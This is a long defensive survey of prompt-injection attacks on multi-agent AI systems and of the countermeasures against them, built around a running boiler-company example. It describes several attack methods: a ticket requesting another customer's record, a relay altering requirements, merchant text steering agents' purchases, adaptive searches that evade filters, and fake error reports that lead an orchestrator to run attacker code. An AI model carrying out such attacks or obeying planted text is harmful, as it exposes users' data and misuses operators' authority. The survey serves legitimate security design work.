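| Shortened handoff | 75.0% | 56.2% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Requirement altered by the relay | 91.7% | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
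| False tool result to a worker | 75.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| False tool result to the merger | 60.4% | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Across the three attacks, unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with JSON to 9.0% with signed lists. The signature mattered only when the relay altered a requirement. The unsigned list did badly in that test because the code enforced the attacker's version of the rule. With a signature, the code detected the change and stopped the job. This prevented unsafe decisions, but the system completed none of the altered tasks correctly, so an attacker who could change messages could still stop it from working.

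In the other conditions, the benefit came from checking the final decision. With no interference, signed lists cut unsafe decisions from 56.2% to 14.6%, but the share of correct decisions stayed at 43.8%. The system refused to act in 39.6% of runs. The checks turned many wrong decisions into refusals, which is useful if a person can take over the case.

Code was also a better checker than a language model. Of the same 61 faulty decisions, the code caught 78.7% and the model caught 59.0%. The model also raised far more false alarms.

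Two somewhat larger models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, did well with JSON when there was no interference. When they used signed lists instead, unsafe decisions rose from 2.8% to 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and from 8.3% to 16.7% for gemma-4-12b. The researchers did not test these increases for statistical significance. Correct decisions fell from 97.2% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 91.7% to 77.8% for gemma-4-12b. In some tasks, the orchestrator had written a requirement incorrectly and the code enforced the mistake. In 8 of 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list.

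When the relay altered a requirement, signing still prevented every unsafe decision, whereas the unsafe decision rates with JSON were 83.3% and 100%. Protection against tampering is therefore the main reason to sign for capable models. Chen and colleagues did not test any leading model, and their tasks were small, so the high error rates for Qwen3-8B are weak evidence about current commercial agents.

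The main experiment used one shared HMAC key. The researchers later rechecked the stored lists with a separate signature key for each run's orchestrator and got the same 832 verdicts. The whole system ran in one process, so they did not test mutual TLS.

### Attacks before the signature

A signature protects only what the orchestrator has already written. In another test, the researchers added one line to the text that the orchestrator read before it made the list. The line withdrew a requirement, changed it or told the orchestrator to leave it out.

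| Model | Unsafe with JSON, before and after | Unsafe with signed lists, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% → 79.2% | 14.6% → 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% → 72.2% | 11.1% → 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% → 97.2% | 16.7% → 97.2% |

Every unsafe decision with a signed list came from a list that was already wrong when the code signed it, so the remaining danger was in the step where the orchestrator turned the request into a list. Checking the quotes did not solve the problem, because the attacker's line was part of the text the orchestrator had received. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the researchers replaced the orchestrator's list with a perfect one, and no unsafe decisions occurred in any of the five original conditions.

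The boiler company has the same problem with the outsider's ticket. The ticket does contain the request for customer 2071's record, so the ticket reader could quote it exactly and the company's code could sign it. To stop the lookup, the code would still have to compare the requested customer with the ticket's owner.

### Checks on the list before signing

Chen and colleagues propose eight rules for the step between writing the list and signing it:

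| Rule | What it requires | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A quote from the request supports every item | Yes |
| Origin | Forwarded or retrieved text cannot create a mandatory item unless someone confirms it | Yes |
| Kind | An item is mandatory only if its quote contains a word such as "must" or "only", or the user confirms it | Yes |
| Completeness | Every passage with such a word has a matching item | Yes |
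| Binding | Every exception refers to the requirement it changes | Yes |
| Confirmation | The user or an approver confirms items that authorise irreversible or external actions | No |
| Refusal | A failed check prevents signing | Yes |
| Audit | The signed record includes a hash of the request and the results of the checks | No |

When the six tested rules were applied to recorded runs, unsafe decisions after the added line fell to zero for all three models. The completeness rule flagged all 76 cases because the user's original requirement no longer had a valid item in the list.

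The rules also refused many requests that contained no attack: 45.8% for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. Of the 22 such requests refused for Qwen3-8B, seven would otherwise have led to unsafe decisions, 11 would have ended in a refusal or failure anyway, and four would have succeeded. The share of correct decisions fell by 8.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for gpt-oss-20b, and did not fall for gemma-4-12b.

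These results are a best case because the attacks used three fixed templates, and some of the words the rules matched came from those templates. A reworded attack might get through, and so might a genuine quote with the wrong number in its rule.

The completeness rule could also miss omissions in the boiler company's tickets, because customers rarely use words like "must" or "only". For example, it would not detect that the ticket reader had left out "My boiler is from 1998". The required `boiler_year` field and a question to the customer would be more useful here than a search for mandatory wording.

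### Signed purchases in the Agent Payments Protocol

Online payments have a similar limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates to show what a user authorised an agent to buy. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), the merchant signs the checkout and the payment mandate includes a hash of it, so verification fails if someone uses the mandate for a different checkout.

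*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that signing a mandate does not make the information behind it trustworthy. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) shows how a merchant can add one sentence to a product description that leads the agent to choose a more expensive item. The sentence contains no instruction and contradicts nothing the user said. The signed cart matches what the shop displayed, so it passes every check in the protocol. The paper tested such attacks on 17 Google builds, two systems from other vendors and three agent frameworks.

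A filter that looks for hidden instructions would find nothing in that sentence. The paper instead proposes a defence called A-VIP, which uses the user's signed intent to limit what the agent may buy. Chen and colleagues report that it raised no false alarms on attacks that leave structural traces. That result does not show how well it handles attacks without such traces.

The boiler company could apply the same idea when it orders parts. If a customer asks for the cheapest pump that fits, code can compare the prices of all compatible pumps in the catalogue and reject a more expensive choice. But if the customer asks for the most reliable one, the catalogue may have no reliability data for the code to compare.

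## Screening message content for hidden instructions and private data

Even with strict schemas and signatures, some free text has to cross the boiler company's boundaries. The ticket reader must read the customer's own words, and the notification agent must write an email that a person can understand. A content check searches this text for private data the receiver should not have or instructions someone has planted.

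| Check | What it needs besides the text | Example at the boiler company |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Nearby words or a checksum, to reduce false alarms | Find a card number in a ticket |
| Trained private-data detector | A rule about who may receive each kind of data | Remove a phone number from a question to the supplier |
| Injection classifier | Training examples that resemble the company's own messages | Flag a ticket that gives orders to an agent |
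| Language model as checker | The sender's role and the user's task | Notice that a stock question also asks for a customer's record |

### Finding private data

A pattern describes the form of data, such as sixteen digits in a row or an access key with a fixed prefix. Code can make the search more precise by requiring a related word nearby or by testing a checksum, a digit calculated from the others. Payment card numbers have a checksum, but about one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes the test, so a long order number can still be mistaken for a card number. Short numbers produce more false matches. For example, a search for the boiler company's four-digit customer numbers would also match the year of every boiler.

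Trained detectors also use the surrounding sentence. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, describe a small model from Cisco that finds 12 kinds of identifier. It can recognise an email address by its form alone, but it needs context, such as a mention of banking, to identify a string of digits. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that, for each kind of identifier, it raised a false alarm on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, the Cisco model found 97.6% of card numbers on one test set, compared with 68.5% and 56.8% for two larger models. For three kinds of number combined, it found all the English examples but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu.

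Such figures also depend on what counts as private data. The original labels in that test set treat "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the data under stricter definitions. The same model output found 92.3% of social security numbers by the new labels and 23.7% by the old ones. They advise using the detector as part of a larger privacy system. The detector's 12 categories leave out names and home addresses, so it could find customer 2071's phone number but not the address.

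### Deciding who may receive the data

The notification agent needs a customer's email address, but the supplier's agent does not. A filter that removes every private detail would stop the company from emailing its customers.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, built a filter called RECONS that detects private values and decides whether the recipient may have each one. If not, it replaces the value with a pseudonym, encrypts it while keeping its format, or deletes it.

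With no filter, the rate of unauthorised disclosure in the test was 96.7%. Deleting every detected value cut the rate to 28.3% but preserved only 20.5% of the disclosures that the rules permitted. RECONS cut the rate to 29.3% and preserved 94.1% of the permitted disclosures. The rules came from the test scenarios, but a company would have to write its own.

Detector misses caused 95.5% of the unauthorised disclosures that remained. Agents often paraphrase private data, which makes it harder to detect. If code removes the database's address and phone fields before any agent turns them into prose, the detector has to search only what customers and agents write.

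The framework also affects how much there is to filter. When Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same 485 scenarios with the same model on eight frameworks, the leak rate was 43.4% on AutoGen and below 1% on four others, including Google's ADK and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

### Classifiers that look for hidden instructions

An injection classifier is a model trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. It scores each new text, and the company sets the score that triggers an alarm.

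*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers on the kind of text that agents receive from tools. Liu ran the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model, so every output was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labeled every changed output as an attack.

At their default settings, the classifiers flagged from 0% to over 90% of harmless outputs. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a message that only confirmed a password change. On AgentDojo, it flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks.

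Liu also measured how many attacks each classifier caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. The third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and answers about code.

| Classifier | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
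| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The same data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with new ones. Training on the short prompts therefore did not help it detect the same attacks in tool outputs, where the surrounding text had an unfamiliar form. Horizon-Labs had trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu searched its main sources and found no overlap with the benchmarks.

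A published score is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will perform on the boiler company's tickets. Liu recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs and choosing a classifier trained on similar text. The company could start with a few hundred old tickets and supplier replies that its staff have checked.

### Comparing a message with a role and a task

A classifier that receives only the text of a request for customer 2071's record cannot determine whether the request is legitimate. A language model used as a checker can also receive the sender's role and the user's task, and judge whether the request fits them.

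Liu tested two small models that read the user's request alongside each tool output. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers caught at the same rate. The checker's instructions probably matter too. Liu's prompt was about unwanted actions, and on BIPIA one of the models caught only 1% of attacks that changed how the agent answered the user's own question.

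Giving a checker more context can make it better informed but also easier to attack. *ScopeJudge* (2026) compares several ways to supply that context. A checker that reads only a written policy, the user's request and the proposed action gives an outsider almost nowhere to put hostile text. Earlier tool outputs help explain an action, but an attacker may have written some of them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model judging hostile text can follow instructions in it. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), such attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against a small Gemma model that was judging other models' answers.

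At the boiler company, even the user's request is untrusted, so a checker that compared the lookup with the ticket might approve the lookup when it shouldn't. It would be safer to give the checker facts from the company's own records and the role of each agent. The model is most useful for questions that code can't answer, such as whether a long message to the supplier asks for anything besides a part.

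### How MAS-Guard combines the checks

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, combine these methods in a system developed at Oracle. The application's owner writes a charter for each agent, which sets out its role, the messages it may send and receive, and its capabilities. A separate configuration, the control plane, lists the agents and the permitted routes between them. In simplified form, a charter for the boiler company's notification agent might look like this:

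```yaml
objective: Write to the customer who opened the ticket
accepted_types: [application/json]
prohibited_content_types: [credential]
prohibited_topics:
  - Details of any other customer
out_of_scope: [code_execution]
```

MAS-Guard then runs three groups of checks:

| Group | What it checks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Routes, message formats and declared capabilities | Ordinary code |
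| Semantic | Whether a message breaks the topic rules in the sender's or receiver's charter | A language model |
| Local | Hidden instructions in user messages and tool results, and actions that do not serve the user's task | Three prompts for a language model, which the paper calls experts |

The checking model, Gemma 4, is separate from the models that run the agents. Local checks need access to an agent's own loop, so an opaque agent, such as the supplier's, gets only message checks.

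Each violation leads to a response that the owner has chosen in advance:

- **Allow:** the message or action goes ahead.
- **Reflect:** the agent receives feedback and can correct itself.
- **Confirm:** the action waits for the user's approval.
- **Block:** MAS-Guard stops the message or action.

If several checks disagree, the strictest response applies. No further model decides between them, so an attacker cannot win by persuading a final judge.

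In the boiler company's application, the local check on tool results might catch the planted request when the ticket reader fetched the ticket. The check on actions would do little to stop the lookup of customer 2071, because it skips any tool the developer has marked as read-only and does not test whether an action's arguments are correct. The semantic check could enforce a rule against disclosing other customers' details, but only if its input included who had opened the ticket.

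### Results on six benchmarks

Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks, with 6,615 attack cases and 1,850 harmless tasks. They used three agent models and compared MAS-Guard with eight other defences. In this table, utility is the average score on the harmless tasks.

| Agent model | Attack success rate, before and after | Utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% → 4.8% | 50.0% → 48.4% |
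| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 30.6% → 4.2% | 50.7% → 50.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 30.9% → 8.8% | 59.0% → 58.4% |

On GPT-5.6-Terra, the other defences left attack success rates between 8.2% and 27.8%. FIDES, which keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work, had the lowest. It beat MAS-Guard on two of the multi-agent benchmarks, with attack success rates of 1.2% against 11.0% on ACIArena and 0.0% against 5.0% on AgentLeak. But its overall utility fell to 43.3%, below the researchers' minimum, the lower end of the unguarded agent's confidence interval. Of MAS-Guard's rivals, only LlamaFirewall (22.1% attack success) and a method that repeats the original task after untrusted text (26.3%) stayed above that minimum.

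MAS-Guard had some advantages in this comparison. The researchers used an AI assistant to write charters for each benchmark from its documentation and from sample tasks outside the test. For AgentLeak, they built a charter for every case from the benchmark's list of permitted and forbidden fields. Any gap in a company's rules would weaken the semantic checks.

### What each group of checks contributed

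The researchers also enabled the groups separately and together, using GPT-5.6-Terra. The last two columns below are averages of their benchmark results, weighted by the number of attack cases.

| Checks in use | All six benchmarks | ACIArena | Four multi-agent benchmarks | Two single-agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 24.0% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Deterministic | 26.4% | 22.3% | 13.3% | 37.4% |
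| Semantic | 21.7% | 12.0% | 5.5% | 35.3% |
| Local | 7.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 5.3% |
| Local and deterministic | 7.7% | 22.2% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Local and semantic | 5.1% | 12.0% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| All three | 4.8% | 11.0% | 5.0% | 4.7% |

Local checks appear to provide nearly all the protection in the overall figures, partly because 3,594 of the 6,615 attack cases come from single-agent tests, which have no messages between agents to check. One of these tests, OverThink, accounts for 2,324 cases. Its attacks hide an irrelevant puzzle in a retrieved document so that the agent wastes computation on it. Local checks cut their success rate from 34.5% to zero. The deterministic and semantic checks could not have helped because the researchers had given them no rules to enforce on OverThink.

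The results were different on the multi-agent benchmarks. Across all four, semantic checks alone did better than local checks alone. In ACIArena, hostile instructions spread from one agent to others. With local checks alone, 23.8% of these attacks succeeded, almost the same as with no checks, and adding semantic checks reduced the rate to 12.0%.

In one case from another benchmark, an attacker who claimed to be a director of e-learning turned a task about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The request had a valid format and used an available capability, and the local checks allowed it. The semantic check blocked it because the charter did not authorize the agent to make it. Semantic checks also made mistakes, and in one harmless task they blocked a request that contained only permitted fields.

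Deterministic checks alone reduced the overall rate from 27.1% to 26.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the attacks used permitted routes and valid formats, so these checks had little to catch. They had no rules on OverThink and no capability rules on the other single-agent benchmark, and on ACIArena the researchers let messages through on unlisted routes. When an attack did break an explicit rule, code could stop it without judging anyone's intentions. In one ACIArena case, it blocked an agent's message for containing a web address that the charter prohibited.

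The experiment also tested only some of the deterministic checks that code can make. It left out the check that the customer in a request owns the ticket.

Two of MAS-Guard's settings favour utility over security. The local checks allow ambiguous cases, and a message goes through if its checks take longer than 45 seconds. Both settings could help an attacker who has time to experiment, but the benchmarks didn't test this because they used attacks prepared in advance.

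### Attackers who adapt to the filter

A real attacker can see which attempts fail and adjust the next one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences this way, including four filters that detect attacks. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. An automated search generated attacks, measured how well they worked and revised the most promising ones. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

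Many of the successful messages read like routine office procedures, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary business messages. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either.

The search received the filter's score after each attempt, an advantage the outsider at the boiler company lacks. But in a competition with more than 500 participants, people produced hundreds of successful attacks against the filters without such close guidance.

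Newer studies find the same weakness, though the size of the effect varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that an attacker who could observe only the outcome of each attempt still succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed tests, including PIGuard. The paper attributes this partly to defences judging each piece of text separately instead of checking whether an action fits the user's task. *PIArena* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks did much better than fixed ones against nearly all the defences it tested.

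*AutoDojo* (2026) found that PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but that PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, cut the agents' utility by a quarter to a half because they also removed harmless text the agents needed. Newly generated attacks had some success against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed ones.

Attackers can gain by trying repeatedly, even when a single attempt rarely works. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks with no separate filter. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The boiler company should therefore limit how many tickets one sender can open and alert staff to repeated alarms from the same address.

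### Filters as one layer

People who build and recommend filters can reply that nobody should rely on a filter alone, and the critics largely agree. Nasr and colleagues consider filters limited but useful, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Liu recommends combining filters with defences that limit what an agent can do.

A second layer of screening adds more protection if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two classifiers trained on similar examples may miss the same message, and each extra classifier adds false alarms. A check in ordinary code doesn't depend on how persuasive the message is. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application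 code that checked the model's answers before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, the attacker was looking for a few planted secrets, and code can find a known secret far more easily than a paraphrased medical history.

Narisetty and colleagues found similar results for Progent, which uses code to limit an agent's tool calls. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They tested one small model with one handwritten attack, and they warn that a stronger attack might still succeed.

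For the boiler company, a classifier on incoming tickets would be worth having if it stopped crude attacks without delaying many genuine customers. A filter on messages to the supplier could catch private data that an agent had copied into its question. Neither tool should decide whether the database releases a record.

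## Restricting where data and requests may travel

Some defences assume that an attacker will eventually get past the filters and deceive an agent. They limit the damage by controlling where the agent's data can go and which other agents it can call. Information-flow control restricts the data by attaching labels to it, while a control-flow graph restricts calls between agents by fixing the permitted routes in advance.

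### Labels for trust and secrecy

An information-flow label is a tag that code attaches to a piece of data and keeps with it. Its integrity part records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and its confidentiality part records who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret.

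When an agent combines several inputs, its output is as untrusted as the least trusted input and as secret as the most secret one. If the confidentiality label is a list of permitted readers, only people on every list may read the output. For two inputs with integrity labels i₁ and i₂ and reader lists R₁ and R₂, the combined label is:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (untrusted if i₁ or i₂ is untrusted, R₁ ∩ R₂)

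For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Code applies this rule without interpreting the text, so persuasive wording in a ticket can't get it a better label. But the rule is crude. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that nobody can yet track labels precisely through a language model, so code has to assume that every input affected the output.

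Costa and colleagues' system checks two policies before a tool runs. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if the request and its arguments are trusted. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

### The labels on customer 2071's record

Suppose the boiler company's code labels everything its agents exchange. "Company" here means its staff and its own agents.

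| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider's ticket | Untrusted | Company, outsider |
| The ticket reader's list of requests | Untrusted | Company, outsider |
| Customer 2071's record in the database | Untrusted, because customers edit their own details | Company, customer 2071 |
| The same record after the lookup | Untrusted | Company |
| The supplier's stock report | Untrusted | Company, supplier, outsider |
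| The whole case file | Untrusted | Company |

The label changes at the lookup because the result depends on both the stored record and the number from the ticket. Only the company remains on the new label, because the outsider is not on the record's list and customer 2071 is not on the ticket's.

When the orchestrator tries to send the case file to the supplier's agent, code blocks the transfer because the supplier is not a permitted reader. At the handoff to the notification agent, code compares each entry with the address on the ticket. The agent receives the stock report but not the record. If customer 2071 had opened the ticket, code would have found a match and let the record through.

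The integrity policy fits this application less well. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's request is trusted and that attacks come from documents and websites. At the boiler company, every request comes from a stranger's ticket, so a strict policy would block every lookup. The company has to write exceptions for the few kinds of request it will accept.

Labels also miss some indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows directly into an output but not what someone can infer from the agent's choices. If the company's reply depends on whether customer 2071 exists, the outsider learns whether the customer exists even though the record never leaves.

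### How FIDES hides untrusted text

Once an ordinary agent reads an untrusted email, everything it does afterwards is untrusted too. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by keeping such text away from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next step:

1. A tool returns some data, and code compares its label with the label of the planner's conversation.
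2. If the data is less trusted or more secret, code stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can use the name as an argument for another tool. Code fills in the contents when the tool runs.
4. If the planner needs a fact from the hidden text, a second model with no tools reads the text and stores its answer in a new variable. A policy may let the planner look at the answer if it is as narrow as yes or no.

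The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, using GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 succeeded against FIDES, because its planner could still open the variables and act on their contents. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either planner.

The zero result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real company would not have a list of the fields that attacks use.

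The protection cost many completed tasks. These are the shares that each planner finished when there was no attack:

| Environment | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding checks to the ordinary planner cut average task completion from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it only to 50%. Some failures were intended, such as those on several banking tasks that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the variable names. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

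Later estimates of how much FIDES reduces utility vary widely. The reduction was less than 7 percentage points in the MAS-Guard comparison, which used a much newer model. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) put FIDES's completion rate at only about 25%.

### CaMeL's fixed plans

FIDES chooses each step as it goes, so it can respond to any result it is allowed to see. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, instead follows a program fixed in advance, but planted text could still change a value in that program, such as the address an email goes to.

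CaMeL uses labels to address this danger. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it passes these labels to a policy, an ordinary Python function that allows or denies the call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completes a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for several agents. When every agent used CaMeL, completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

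Most of the failures occurred because the program could no longer change when the agents found new information. In some, an agent couldn't find data for the exact machine or dates requested, so it returned data for similar ones, which the program then used. The boiler company could have the same problem if the supplier's agent had no pump for a 1998 boiler and gave the part number of a pump for a 1999 model. A program that expected only a part number would put the wrong pump in the reply. The supplier's answer should therefore include the boiler model, so that code can compare it with the customer's.

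### Labels that travel between agents

When CaMeL protects each agent separately, a value loses its label as soon as one agent pastes it into a request to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which splits every request into two parts. In simplified form, the boiler company's handoff might look like this:

```python
notification_agent(
    message="Tell the customer whether the part is in stock.",
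    variables={"stock": supplier_report},
)
```

The receiving planner reads `message` but sees only the names of the variables. The variables keep their labels, and code rejects the call if any part of `message` depends on a tool's output. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered task completion by 3.2 percentage points beyond the drop from CaMeL itself. For the two strongest models, the additional drop was less than one point.

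Its tests measured only whether attacks could add steps, because the researchers switched off the policies about who may read what. The tests therefore don't show how well it would protect customer 2071's record. The software can also miss indirect influence. If untrusted data determines which branch of a program runs, a value set in that branch may keep a trusted label. Multi-CaMeL also requires each agent to have a single caller, so it can't support the boiler company's shared case file or ticket queue.

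*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes a looser approach that leaves the agents free to plan. A language model labels the original request, for example as involving credentials, and code copies the labels to every message and handoff. Before any irreversible action, such as sending data outside, code checks the whole path that led to it and allows the action only if the task needs it and its target is authorised.

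Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The completion rate for harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. When the researchers disguised the harmful requests with known jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safety training), up to 32.3% succeeded. These results suggest labels are much weaker when a model has to assign them by reading the request. The boiler company can set most of its labels from facts in its own records, such as who opened a ticket.

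### How labels spread

Labels only become stricter as data moves, so after enough steps nearly everything is labeled untrusted and secret. Researchers call this label creep. In the boiler company's application, a single lookup would make the whole case file unreadable outside the company. If the notification agent had to work from the whole file, it couldn't answer the question about the pump.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how the arrangement of agents affects label creep, without running any language models. The simulation generated tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls ended up with a sensitive label.

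Sending all messages through a central orchestrator spread labels the most. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls labeled sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher than with direct connections, because the orchestrator picked up the label of everything it passed on. A hub is easier to monitor because it has fewer routes, so a company has to weigh that against the wider spread of labels. The boiler company could keep its hub and have the orchestrator pass records by name without reading them, as FIDES does.

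Labels also spread less when the researchers gave all the sensitive tools to a few agents. The boiler company already does this by giving only the records agent access to the database. But even in the best arrangement, labels spread along the connections the task required. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a usable system also needs a safe way to lower labels. They counted labelled calls, not failed tasks, so the effect on real work could be smaller or larger.

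### Who may lower a label

Declassification means lowering a confidentiality label, and endorsement means treating untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. The boiler company needs both for an ordinary question about a pump. The part number comes from a ticket that only the company and the customer may read, so sending it to the supplier requires declassification. Letting the ticket start a stock check requires endorsement.

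*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives this authority to a policy that a user, administrator or developer has set, and bars outside content from widening it. An agent should not be able to lower a label by explaining why doing so is safe, because a deceived agent will also have an explanation. SafeFlow likewise lets a model supply evidence but never clear a label.

An exception should specify the field, the purpose and the receiver. For example, the boiler company might release only a part number to the supplier, and only for a stock check. Code should copy that number from the ticket reader's message, which existed before anyone looked up the customer's record. If the orchestrator chose the number instead, an attacker who deceived it could have it encode data from the record in its choice of part numbers. With 2,000 parts in the catalogue, four stock checks would be enough to convey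 a ten-digit telephone number.

A signature proves only who wrote the data, so it can support an exception but shouldn't create one automatically. A person can approve unusual cases, but Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many approval requests start approving them without thought.

### Applications that do not carry labels

Labels work only where software maintains them. The email service will deliver a message without checking who may read its contents, and the supplier's agent may pass a question on to anyone. The company should therefore treat sending data to any such system as a final release and check the label first. After that, only its contract with the receiver restricts what happens to the data.

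Data can also lose its label when it leaves a system and later returns. For example, an employee might export customer records to a spreadsheet that an agent later reads to write a report. If code treats unlabelled data as public, the agent can send the records anywhere. A safer default is to treat unlabelled data as untrusted and readable only inside the company until someone with authority changes the label.

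Two recent systems track labels below the application level. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line shell for agents, stores labels with the files themselves, so they remain when another agent opens a file in a later session. It also assigns a default label to agents that don't supply one. Programs outside its protected environment can still change the labels. *ActPlane* (2026) has the operating system track labels as programs start other programs, read and write files, and open network connections. This covers software that was never designed for labels. However, ActPlane makes label creep worse because it never removes a label during a session. Neither system can track data after it moves to another company's computers.

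### Hijacking the route between agents

Labels follow the data, but an attacker can also target the orchestrator's choice of which agent works next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested this in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), using three open-source frameworks and models from 2024. Their test web pages and files contained what looked like an error report calling for a further step. The agent that read this content passed the error on as a genuine result. The orchestrator then tried to solve the problem by calling an agent that could run code, which ran the attacker's program.

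Each agent did its normal job, and the orchestrator became a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Across five set-ups, the attacks succeeded in 45% to 64% of attempts on average, while older prompt injections almost never worked. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, but the file-reading agent wrote some and a third agent ran it.

The attack also worked in a set-up that called its agents in a fixed order, because the agent that ran code had a turn in every task, whether the task needed it or not. The reported average success rate for this set-up is 58%, but its rates for the four models range from 60% to 100%, so the exact figure is doubtful.

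### Graphs of permitted calls

A control-flow graph lists which agent may call which, and in what order. To be useful as a defence, it should include only the agents that a particular task needs. The boiler company could define one route for each kind of request in the ticket reader's message:

| Request | Permitted route after the ticket reader |
|---|---|
| `part_fit` | Supplier's agent, then notification agent |
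| `order_status` or `own_details` | Records agent, then notification agent |
| `other` | A person |

Code in the orchestration layer would refuse any other call. If the supplier's reply to a question about a pump contained an instruction to look up a customer, the orchestrator might try to follow it, but the code would block the call because the records agent is not on that route.

Attackers have defeated earlier defences that relied on a model to judge whether each step was aligned with the user's goal. ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, instead generates a graph of the permitted sequences of agent calls for a task and adds rules for each call. It blocks any call that departs from the graph or breaks a rule.

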